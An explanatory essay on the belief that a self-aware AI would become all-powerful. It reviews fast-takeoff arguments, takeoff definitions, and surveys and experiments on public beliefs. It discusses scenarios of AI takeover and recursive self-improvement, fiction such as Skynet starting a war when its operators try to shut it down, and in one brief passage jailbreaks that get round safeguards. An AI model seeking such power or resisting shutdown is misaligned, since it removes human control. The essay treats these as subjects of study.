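# The Assumption That a Self-Aware AI Would Become All-Powerful, and the Dispute over Fast Takeoff

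## What the assumption says and what its terms mean

The omnipotence assumption is that a self-aware artificial intelligence (AI) would quickly gain practically unlimited knowledge and power. It underlies many films and novels in which a machine becomes aware of itself and soon nobody can stop it. Researchers instead disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI systems could raise capability from roughly the human level to far beyond it within days or months, or whether this would take years or decades. The idea of such rapid improvement goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". One can take either side in that dispute and still reject the omnipotence assumption, because the expert arguments concern what machines can do, whether or not they are self-aware.

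### Four claims in one

The assumption looks like a single thought, but it contains four claims:

1. Self-awareness brings great ability.
2. A self-aware machine would have one predictable character, usually a wish to rule.
3. Its ability would grow suddenly.
4. Great ability amounts to unlimited power.

Any one of these could be true while the other three are false. Suppose a mediocre research program became excellent by using information about its own weaknesses. Self-awareness, in one sense of the word, would then have brought great ability. Yet such programs might differ in temperament as much as people do, take thirty years to perfect, and still have to wait for factories and permits. Or suppose every conscious machine wanted to rule. These machines could all be unintelligent, improve slowly, and operate in a world where even a genius needs allies and money to gain power.

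Sudden growth in ability has a narrow precedent. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in days by playing against itself. Nobody needs to suppose that the program was aware or wanted anything beyond the game, and its skill gave it no power outside the game. Intelligence might lead to unlimited power, but machines with no inner life and many different aims might acquire that power over a century.

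The four claims are logically separate, but one can make another more likely. Sudden growth, for instance, would make unchecked power more likely because rivals and governments would have less time to respond. AI could also be dangerous without all four being true. An AI with no inner life, no wish to rule and far less than unlimited power could still do enormous harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal. Refuting one claim would therefore disprove the popular story, but it would not show that advanced AI is safe.

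Experts, too, sometimes confuse the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of its power. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, distinguishes the two. The group finds it quite plausible that AI would far surpass human experts soon after automating AI research. Whether such AI could then build molecular nanotechnology within a couple of years is a separate question that depends on how hard nanotechnology is to build. The group complains that almost nobody has tried to work that out.

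### Intelligence, experience and self-knowledge

Nobody can test whether awareness brings ability if the word "intelligence" already includes awareness. Defining intelligence by performance avoids this problem. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed psychologists' definitions and found some recurring features: an individual deals with its surroundings, succeeds or fails at some goal, and has to learn because it cannot know the surroundings fully in advance. They concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still examines this definition among the main candidates.

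Legg and Hutter also gave it a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment, which may be a game, a maze or anything else that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the sum runs over all environments. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. A chess program scores low however well it plays, because it earns reward in very few environments. No procedure can compute K in general, so the formula is an ideal and can't be used as a test.

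Legg and Hutter's measure does not refer to what goes on inside the agent, and critics have objected to this. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would count as intelligent if it really did succeed across a huge range of environments. Consciousness matters to their measure only to the extent that it measurably affects performance, though they add that this does not deny that consciousness exists. Performance is the relevant subject when the worry is that nobody could stop the machine, although the definition may leave out what some readers mean by "intelligence", which is a mind that understands. The definition also leaves the link between awareness and ability open to evidence, since any improvement in performance from awareness would raise the score.

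Under this formula, a highly intelligent agent earns about as much reward as its environment allows, so high intelligence does not imply omnipotence. Even a perfect agent gains nothing in an environment where no action leads to reward.

"Self-awareness" is the more ambiguous term, because people ordinarily use it for two things without distinguishing them. One is subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. A creature or system has it if there is something it is like to be that creature or system. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the general public, used "subjective experience" to cover both consciousness (the capacity for any experience at all) and sentience (the capacity for experiences that are good or bad).

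The other is self-knowledge, meaning usable information that a system has about its own workings, abilities and situation. A satellite whose software tracks its failing battery and shuts down instruments to compensate has a little self-knowledge, though it presumably feels nothing. A mouse in pain very likely has experience but knows almost nothing about its own workings. Researchers can define self-knowledge entirely by function. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) does this for a demanding form of it, introspection, which the paper defines as a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation. In the films, the machine usually begins to feel and to understand its own code at the same moment.

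### From human level to superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower threshold, and its definitions vary widely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other forecasters they review require a system that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Given the same course of events, a forecaster using the easier standard would date AGI earlier and so find a longer transition from AGI to superintelligence.

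Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which are then better at making the next improvement. Zhang and colleagues separate this from other kinds of self-modification using a three-level scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the lowest level, a program rewrites its own code without becoming better at anything, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. At the second, a program may tune its performance within a fixed method, with gains that shrink as the method nears its limits. Only at the third does a system improve its way of making improvements, so that each gain can lead to more without an obvious ceiling. Zhang and colleagues have in mind systems that work on themselves, but the loop can also run through a laboratory if its models write the code and run the experiments that produce their successors,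 with people still involved.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to make capability rise faster and faster. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes it from machines overtaking people at one task after another without any runaway process. One large survey of machine-learning researchers defined the explosion numerically, as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

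Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established much of the vocabulary, called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Much of the current argument is about takeoffs in his moderate range, so it is more useful to call a takeoff fast if it lasts days to months and gradual if it lasts years or more. Even then, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

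Several researchers have proposed criteria for takeoff speed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double; doubling in four years requires roughly 19 percent a year. Even a slow takeoff, by this definition, would therefore involve faster world growth than any in living memory. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, prefers to measure progress in physical technology. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she supposes that AI takes over all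 the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft.

Whether a takeoff has occurred can depend on which of these measures is used. Capability might rise sharply inside a laboratory for months before the company released anything, and economic statistics would show no takeoff during that time. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society measurably changes.

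### How soon, how fast and how smoothly

People who disagree about takeoff are often answering different questions. One is how soon AI will reach roughly human level. Another is how fast it will go from there to far beyond human level. A third is how smoothly its capability will change, meaning whether it will follow its earlier trend or jump well above what that trend predicted. Such a jump is called a discontinuity.

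When a takeoff happens and how fast it goes are easy to distinguish. A commenter on the forum post *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* notes that, at the extreme, one person can consistently expect an explosive takeoff next week, and another a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. Speed and smoothness are harder to distinguish, because a steep curve looks like a jump when plotted over a long period. If some measure of capability doubles every year, then every six months, then every month, growth becomes very fast without any break in the pattern. If the measure instead leaps tenfold overnight and then barely moves for twenty years, the takeoff is slow but includes a discontinuity.

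Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* suggests what might cause a smooth or a sudden takeoff. In a smooth takeoff, early AI speeds up AI research a little, its successors speed it up more, and later systems do nearly all the work, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. In a sudden takeoff, a single insight takes AI from far below human level directly to human level or beyond.

The usual terms obscure all this, because many writers say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that newcomers hear "slow" and conclude that powerful AI is far off. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". Human-level AI may well arrive sooner if development is smooth, because useful AI is already helping to build better AI along the way. In a sharp takeoff, AI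 tends to contribute little to its own development until late. This is only a tendency, but it shows how a forecast of "slow" takeoff can go with an early date. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a case for wanting that combination.

The speed of a takeoff could affect whether developers can fix safety problems after deployment. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates this in its textbook with jailbreaks, which are tricks users employ to get round a language model's safeguards. Developers now find a jailbreak and patch it in the next version. In a fast takeoff there might be no safe next version, so they would have to solve the problem before deployment.

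### Three parties

Here, "the public view" means the assumption that becoming self-aware would make an AI all-powerful. Many people hold only parts of this view.

Proponents of fast takeoff agree with the public that an AI's ability could grow suddenly, and often that this would bring overwhelming power. But their argument does not depend on the AI becoming self-aware. Hastings-Woodhouse, who finds the arguments for an intelligence explosion compelling, answers the objection that machines lack consciousness by replacing "intelligence" with "capability". On this view, the concern is whether a system can solve problems and pursue goals effectively.

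Sceptics of a fast takeoff hold different views. Cotra reads some of them as expecting AGI within a few years but little change afterwards, perhaps an extra half a percentage point of economic growth. Others, whom Sarma and colleagues describe as holding a "persistent bottleneck" view, think that limits on hardware or data, or missing theory, could delay true superintelligence until a decade or more after AI fully automates research.

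Gradualists expect very powerful AI to arrive by degrees. The economist Robin Hanson argued their side against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* names Christiano as Hanson's successor. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) doubts that a small group will make a sudden breakthrough. He instead expects a continuous acceleration, in which somewhat weaker AI has already transformed the world before the most powerful kind appears.

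## What the public believes about self-aware AI, and why

The researchers whose surveys appear here asked people whether an AI with experiences would be more dangerous, which jobs a machine would need experiences to do, when sentient and superintelligent machines will arrive, and how today's chatbots compare with people. None asked directly whether a self-aware AI would become all-powerful, and the answers only partly support the assumption that it would. Most Americans expect an AI with experiences to be more dangerous than one without, but most do not think a machine needs experiences to grow rich, run a political campaign or develop a scientific theory.

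### Danger and ability

In May 2024, Noemi Dreksler and eight colleagues asked about danger in the survey behind *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They recruited 825 US adults through Prolific, an online platform for finding paid research participants, and set quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and politics. They also surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published in leading venues.

Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 percent disagreed. Among the researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed. Each person saw only half of the survey's statements, so these percentages come from 383 members of the public and 263 researchers. Only about 6 percent of the invited researchers took part, and they may not be typical of their field. But the invitation did not reveal the topic,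 so the survey is less likely to have attracted mainly people with strong views about machine consciousness.

"More dangerous" is a much weaker claim than "all-powerful". A dog in pain is more dangerous than a calm one, though no stronger. Similarly, someone might expect a machine that can suffer to bear grudges or refuse orders without expecting it to be any cleverer. Dreksler and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons, but they did ask whether AI with experience would be able to behave more morally towards humanity, and 38 percent of the public agreed while 24 percent disagreed. The public therefore leans towards thinking that experience could make a machine both more dangerous and more capable of behaving morally, which fits a worry about its motives at least as well as a worry about its power.

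The survey also tested more directly whether people think subjective experience brings ability. Dreksler and colleagues listed thirteen tasks and asked which ones an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience. About 420 members of the public and 280 researchers answered. For some of the tasks, the table shows the percentage of each group who thought experience was necessary.

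| Task | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68 | 43 |
| Act as a fair judge | 61 | 33 |
| Write a complex book | 56 | 34 |
| Compose evocative music | 46 | 27 |
| Run a political campaign | 33 | 20 |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31 | 25 |
| Write a bestseller | 26 | 16 |
| Compose a top-40 song | 24 | 13 |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20 | 10 |

For every task, the public was more likely than the researchers to consider experience necessary. But the ranking of the tasks is evidence against the omnipotence assumption. People most often considered experience necessary for tasks that involve understanding someone else's feelings or situation. They seldom thought it was needed for what a machine would require to take over, such as money, political skill and scientific knowledge.

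The survey asked about two versions of some tasks. 26 percent of the public thought an AI would need experience to write a bestseller, but 56 percent thought it would need experience to write a complex book. For films, the figures were 27 percent for a blockbuster and 51 percent for one that resonates with its audience. Many people evidently think that experience gives work depth, and that a machine could succeed commercially without it. Opinion surveys cannot establish whether experience actually adds any ability.

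### Forecasts of sentience and superintelligence

If people believed that a machine would become all-powerful once it became aware, they should expect sentient AI and superintelligence to arrive at about the same time, and at first glance they do. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute runs with samples that match the US adult population. In 2023, the median forecasts for sentient AI, human-level AI and superintelligence were all five years.

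Many people may have given a round number because they did not know what the terms meant. Another possibility is that the public does not distinguish between a machine that feels, one that equals us and one that far surpasses us, but the rest of the data fits the first explanation better.

The same people who expected human-level AI in five years expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in only two, although specialists use the two terms almost interchangeably. If people had thought of all these systems as one machine, AGI should have had the same date as the others. If they had understood the terms as specialists do, AGI and human-level AI should have had similar dates, with superintelligence at the same time or later. Anthis and colleagues defined sentience and large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) for people, but not AGI or superintelligence. Perhaps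 "general" suggested something ordinary, like the chatbots that had just become famous.

The survey's design also limits what the matching medians can show. The forecast for sentient AI came from a sample of 1,169 people in April and May 2023, and the other three came from a different sample of 1,099 people between May and July, so nobody can check whether people who expected early sentience also expected early superintelligence. Two medians can match even if hardly anyone gave the same answer to both questions. The medians also leave out everyone who answered "never", and answers varied widely. For each kind of AI, more than a quarter of people thought it already existed or would exist within a year.

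When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public for the year by which AI with subjective experience would be as likely as not to exist, the median answer was 2050. That is more than two decades later than the AIMS figure, although the surveys took place only a year apart. The surveys differed in their samples, definitions and form of question, but a gap this large suggests that most people had no settled forecast before they were asked.

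The matching medians therefore do not show that the public believes in instant takeoff. They put human-level AI and superintelligence in the same year, but people who were unsure what the terms meant could produce that result without having any view about the speed of the transition. Even someone who firmly expected sentience and superintelligence in the same year might think that both would result from better computers, without either causing the other.

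Many people fear an AI catastrophe, but most think powerful AI can be controlled. In the 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues found that 57 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, and 48 percent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

Support for bans follows a similar pattern. About 70 percent of this sample would ban the development of sentience in AI, and 63 percent would ban AGI that is smarter than humans. The most popular ban, at 72 percent, was on robot-human hybrids, which few people imagine as all-powerful. A general unease about blurring the line between people and machines would explain all three figures, so the similar support for the first two bans need not mean that people expect a sentient AI to become all-powerful.

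### How far to trust the samples

The next AIMS wave, in November and December 2024, was partly a test of whether answers depend on where respondents are recruited. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same questions to 1,099 adults from the market-research firm Ipsos and other panels, and to 1,510 adults from Prolific. The two groups differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions, even though the researchers had used Prolific's "representative sample" option, which many psychologists rely on.

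In the panel sample, 17 percent believed that sentient AI already exists, compared with 11 percent on Prolific. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66 percent in the panel sample and 57 percent on Prolific. The Prolific volunteers also saw less risk in AI and were more familiar with it. Among them, 64 percent had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the panel sample. Pauketat and colleagues found that age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the differences in opinion, so researchers can't easily correct Prolific results by reweighting them.

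Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public sample on Prolific, where volunteers tend to worry less than the general public. The true share of Americans who think AI with experience would be more dangerous may well be higher than 59 percent. Pauketat and colleagues did not ask that question, so any estimate of the difference would be unreliable.

Support for a ban on sentient AI rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in the 2024 wave. Chatbots became household products over roughly the same period, but the share of people who thought that some AI was already sentient did not rise between 2023 (19 percent) and 2024 (17 percent).

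### Intelligence without experience

People also seem able to see a machine as intelligent without believing it has feelings. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on twenty mental capacities. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, happiness and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

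Colombatto and colleagues then tested whether these beliefs affected people's behavior. Each participant answered forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the participant saw advice attributed to ChatGPT and could switch. The advice actually came from earlier human participants, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format. It disagreed with the participant's first answer on about 39 percent of questions, and participants switched on 58 percent of those.

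People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience took it slightly less often. The researchers also asked participants directly how conscious they thought ChatGPT was, and found strong evidence that those who saw it as more conscious were not more likely to follow its advice. If people generally assumed that consciousness makes a machine more knowledgeable, those participants should have followed it more.

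The experiment has limits. A quiz about populations is a narrow test, and advice about a divorce might have produced a different pattern. Participants who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT also said they trusted it more in general, which didn't match how they behaved in the experiment. The participants came from Prolific, and the 2023 AIMS survey had a more representative sample. People in that survey gave large language models an average of 58 out of 100 for analytical thinking and 33 for experiencing emotions. They also rated intelligence well above feeling, but by a much smaller margin than participants in the experiment did.

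The public also does not regard present AI as far superior to people. In July 2026, YouGov, a polling company, asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI is currently able to think better or worse than the average person. Thirty-three percent answered "better", 29 percent answered "worse", and 25 percent said about the same. Americans split almost evenly when asked to compare AI with the average college professor.

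These results count against the idea that the public is simply dazzled by computers. They count less against the omnipotence assumption, which is about what would happen after a machine became self-aware. Someone who thinks today's chatbots are mediocre and unfeeling could consistently believe that a future one will become self-aware and take over the world. In fact, for the change to be sudden, the machine has to be unimpressive beforehand.

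### Fiction

Writers commonly attribute the belief that a self-aware AI would become all-powerful to fiction, religion, the way people perceive minds, and the habits of reading human motives into machines and treating intelligence as a single scale. The experiments cited here directly test only the likeness between gods and machines, and they are small. The evidence for the other explanations is indirect or, in the case of fiction, almost entirely circumstantial.

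Fiction supplies the image of a self-aware, all-powerful AI. In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask the resulting machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now, and a bolt of lightning kills the man who lunges for the switch. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer. It joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, and they use the missiles to make humanity obey. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down.

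Self-awareness explains less of the machines' power in these plots than people may remember. Brown's machine starts with the computing power of an entire civilisation. Colossus and Skynet are powerful because governments have already given them missiles, and Skynet's learning is accelerating before it becomes self-aware.

More recent examples are plentiful. O'Hara and Vaughan, who study the treatment of AI as divine, list *The Matrix*, *Dune* and the novel *Neuromancer* among the works that put AI in god-like roles. People might plausibly draw on such works if they had little other knowledge of AI. In late 2024, 48 percent of the AIMS panel sample reported none of the listed experiences with AI, which included talking to one, discussing AI with a friend and reading a book about AI ethics.

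But a story's popularity does not show that it causes a belief. Films about frightening machines may be popular because audiences already fear machines. To test whether the films cause the belief, researchers could show some people a film like *Terminator 2* and others an unrelated film, then ask both groups what a self-aware AI could do. None of the studies cited here did this.

The closest evidence on whether fiction makes people fear AI is mixed. Pauketat and colleagues asked how often people read or watched material about AI, including films, comics, news and journal papers. Their analysis of the differences between their two samples implies that people who consumed more of this material saw more mind in AI but felt less threatened by it. If fiction were the main source of fear, heavy consumers would probably be more afraid. But the question didn't separate fiction from news and research,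 so frightening films could still increase fear even if the combined measure doesn't show it.

### Gods and machines

The all-powerful AI of fiction clearly resembles a god. *Blessed by the algorithm*, a study of religious language about AI online, draws on the scholar Robert Geraci, who argues that AI can play the part of a single god in visions of the end of the world. Geraci borrows an older description of the divine as something that both terrifies and attracts people. Predictions that superintelligence will bring either extinction or paradise show the same mix of terror and attraction.

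Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, tested whether ordinary people make this connection. In their first experiment, 76 psychology students at a French university answered questions about their feelings towards gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. The questions came from a scale designed to measure attitudes towards God, and covered trust (for example, whether the entity would protect you), anger and disappointment. The researchers then clustered the five entities by how similar the answers about them were. AI and robots were close together, with gods as their nearest neighbours, and humans and animals formed a separate group.

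In the students' answers, negative feelings about gods, such as disappointment and anger, were closely linked to negative feelings about AI and robots, but positive feelings were only weakly linked. None of the questions measured how much power people thought an AI had, so the experiment cannot show that anyone considered it omnipotent.

The second experiment tested for associations that people might not report or even notice. For a quarter of a second, participants saw a word or phrase for gods, artificial beings, natural beings or something neutral, between two rows of symbols. They then saw a string of letters and had to decide as fast as they could whether it was a real word. Some of the real words were religious, such as "sanctuary", and others were neutral, such as "silhouette". People recognise a word faster when something related to it has just come to mind, so a faster response to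 religious words would suggest a link with whatever appeared before them.

After a reference to either gods or artificial beings, the 49 participants recognised religious words an average of 59 milliseconds faster than neutral ones. The average advantage was only 8 milliseconds after a reference to natural beings and 2 milliseconds after the neutral phrase.

This is experimental support for an association, though from a small sample and only twelve religious words. It doesn't show that people hold a corresponding belief. In experiments of this kind, the word "doctor" speeds up recognition of "nurse", even though people don't think doctors are nurses. Spatola and Urbanska also suggest that people may instead be sorting things into those like themselves and those unlike themselves, and so grouping gods with machines simply because neither is human. That would explain the first experiment well,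 but it is less clear why it would make people quicker to recognise "sanctuary", unless religious words in general make people think of the non-human.

In a larger experiment on the same idea, reported in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, psychologists had 1,400 people read about three recent advances, either in AI or in other sciences. The AI group read about ChatGPT, for instance, while the science group read about a brain region involved in sign language. The AI group associated the advances with laws of nature much less than the science group did. The researchers suspected that people see AI, like God, as able to operate outside those laws.

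That would be close to a belief in omnipotence, but the measure does not establish it. As the researchers acknowledge, being unassociated with laws of nature is not the same as being free of them. The low rating could also simply reflect that ChatGPT is a product, whereas brain research discovers facts about nature. People might rate a new tax program just as low without believing that it could break the laws of nature.

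Studies of religious people do not settle the matter either. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often. The paper describes chatbots as seeming "quasi-omnipotent", but Zheng and colleagues did not ask participants whether they saw them that way. The best explanation in their data was that religious people seek moral advice more often from all kinds of sources. Belief in the chatbot's moral authority explained a smaller part, and people can hold that belief without thinking the chatbot is a god.

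### Doing and feeling

Research on how people perceive minds gives a further reason to doubt that religion alone explains the omnipotence assumption. In a 2007 study, the psychologists Gray, Gray and Wegner found that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel such things as hunger, fear and pleasure). A baby scores high on experience and low on agency. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, a comparison of Fiji and North America, reports that such research found North Americans credit God with almost nothing but agency. They believe God knows and judges, but does not get hungry or feel pain.

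The most powerful mind these people can imagine therefore has very little feeling. If they modelled a powerful AI on God, they should expect it to be brilliant and cold. Colombatto's participants saw something similar in ChatGPT, though far less capable. The religious image can explain why people imagine an AI with immense power, but it can't as easily explain why they think it must first begin to feel.

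The word "consciousness" complicates this argument. The summary in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* lists consciousness among God's capacities for agency, alongside intelligence and morality. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who called ChatGPT conscious tended to rate it higher on both experience and intelligence, although the link with experience was stronger. Some people may therefore take a machine that "becomes conscious" to be one that begins to think and decide for itself. For them, a conscious machine would be a capable one partly by definition. "Self-awareness" is ambiguous in the same way, and this ambiguity may account for some of the assumption's appeal.

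The evidence is also culturally narrow, since nearly all of it comes from the United States and France. The detached, all-knowing God is familiar from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* notes that it may be much less common elsewhere. If this image of God shapes what people expect of AI, their expectations should vary with the gods they know, but evidence from so few countries cannot show whether that happens.

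### Human motives

*How AI's Self-Prolongation Influences People's Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind* describes how people who try to work out what an AI "thinks" or "feels" fall back on what they know about other people. People who gained great power have often used it to dominate others, so someone who imagines a machine with a mind may also imagine it with the human wish to rule, even if nothing about the machine would give it that wish.

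This explanation would account for the finding that 59 percent of the public think AI with experience is more dangerous. Experience includes feelings, and feelings suggest motives such as resentment and ambition. Colombatto and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why people who believed ChatGPT could feel took less of its advice. They may have thought an emotional machine would be more volatile or biased. On this account, people fear a self-aware machine because it might turn against them, and they don't need a theory of how awareness would make it stronger.

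There is only modest evidence that people see such motives in today's AI. In the 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues asked how far large language models have various capacities, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 44 for seeking power, 43 for having their own motivations and 41 for self-awareness. Being friendly with humans averaged 51, so people did not single out power-seeking as the typical trait of these models. Averages in the forties could mean that most people were mildly doubtful or that the public was sharply divided.

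A complex mind seems to amplify the dislike that some people already have for robots. Grundke et al. (2024) ran two online experiments, in which 391 and 617 participants read descriptions of a robot with or without complex, human-like capabilities. People with more negative attitudes towards robots showed a stronger aversion to the robot with the complex mind relative to the simpler one. However, the experiments concerned aversion, and people can be averse to a robot without believing that it wants power or could get it.

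### One scale of intelligence

People often speak as if intelligence were a single ladder, with insects near the bottom, then dogs, children, ordinary adults and geniuses. If it were, a machine that surpassed the geniuses would be better than everyone at everything, and it would be natural to expect it to keep improving. The writer Kevin Kelly and the psychologist Steven Pinker both reject this view of intelligence, but their rejection doesn't show whether the public holds it.

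YouGov's July 2026 poll contains evidence both for and against the idea that people rank AI on a single scale of intelligence. The share of respondents who said AI thinks better than the average toddler exceeded the share who said it thinks worse by 45 percentage points. That margin fell to 40 points for an elementary school student, 27 for a high school student and 1 for a college professor, which is what one would expect if people were using such a scale.

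When the pollsters asked about different kinds of reasoning, however, many people evidently recognized that a machine can be good at one thing and poor at another. For questions that require factual knowledge, 44 percent thought AI was better than humans and 18 percent thought it was worse. For complex reasoning, the figures were 33 and 28 percent, and for creativity they were 25 and 37 percent.

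Perhaps people use the ladder when they are asked for a single verdict. They will say whether AI thinks better than a professor, just as they will say whether one city is nicer than another. The omnipotence assumption also involves a single verdict, because it concerns a machine's ability in general and not its ability at chemistry or persuasion. This conjecture would explain how people who recognise different kinds of ability could still find the story natural. An experiment could test it by asking some people to rate an AI skill by skill before they predict what it could do, and asking others to predict straight away. If the ladder matters, the first group should predict that the AI could do less.

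### The pull of the "god scenario"

The image of an all-powerful machine can influence even people who know the subject. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, an essay for AI Impacts, Wulfsohn (2018) described how this image affected his own thinking. His "god scenario" is an intelligence explosion that suddenly produces a machine with complete power over humanity. It leaves out self-awareness, so it is a version of what proponents of fast takeoff fear rather than of the public view, though both end with an all-powerful machine.

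Wulfsohn was troubled that the scenario dominated his thinking even though, if asked, he would have put its probability well below 50 percent. He acknowledged other possibilities, such as a slow progression from human-level AI or a wait of hundreds of years, but they felt much less real to him. He could not enjoy a video of a dog barking at its own reflection, because it made him think of how helpless humanity might one day be.

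He suggests several reasons. He liked science fiction, so he could easily picture the scenario. He valued intelligence so highly that his self-esteem depended on his own. The idea of a mind so far above ours terrified him, but it also thrilled him as Superman thrills audiences. He first read about the idea in a gripping blog post, and famous people took it seriously. His profession had also made him used to worrying about unlikely but serious threats.

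Several of these reasons match the explanations offered for the public's beliefs, including fiction, reverence for intelligence, and the mixture of terror and attraction that Geraci finds in religion. The reasons come from one man's introspection, though, and he asked readers for their own experiences because he lacked data. He suspected that many people in AI safety had felt the same pull, but he had no basis for concluding that it had misled them.

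The vividness of the scenario is not evidence for or against it. Proponents of fast takeoff offer arguments, and the soundness of those arguments doesn't depend on what first drew people to them. Wulfsohn still considered the god scenario a real possibility that people should prepare for, but it dominated his thinking less after he did research that required him to think through other futures in detail. As those futures became more concrete, they began to seem as real to him as the god scenario.

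## The case for a fast takeoff

The expert case for a fast takeoff grew out of a single paragraph published in 1965 by I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good asked his readers to imagine an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and he believed that human survival depended on building it early, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

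Good's conclusion goes further than his premises. A machine that surpasses every human engineer can design a better machine than any engineer could, but it doesn't follow that its successor will be much better, or that each new generation will take less time to develop than the last. Later proponents have mostly worked on supporting these two claims.

### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into steps so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

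1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each step assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other such systems. A war or a ban could stop them. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation, where people or the machines themselves decide not to continue.

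He supports the first step partly by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can plan, so they should be able to do it faster. The second step relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that yields more intelligent systems when somebody improves it. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, because past a certain point, improving the simulation only makes it more faithful to the brain. But today's AI is produced by learning algorithms, which programmers can usually improve.

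The argument depends most on its third step, which requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Both series begin with the same improvement, so observers could not tell from an impressive first round of self-improvement which one was under way.

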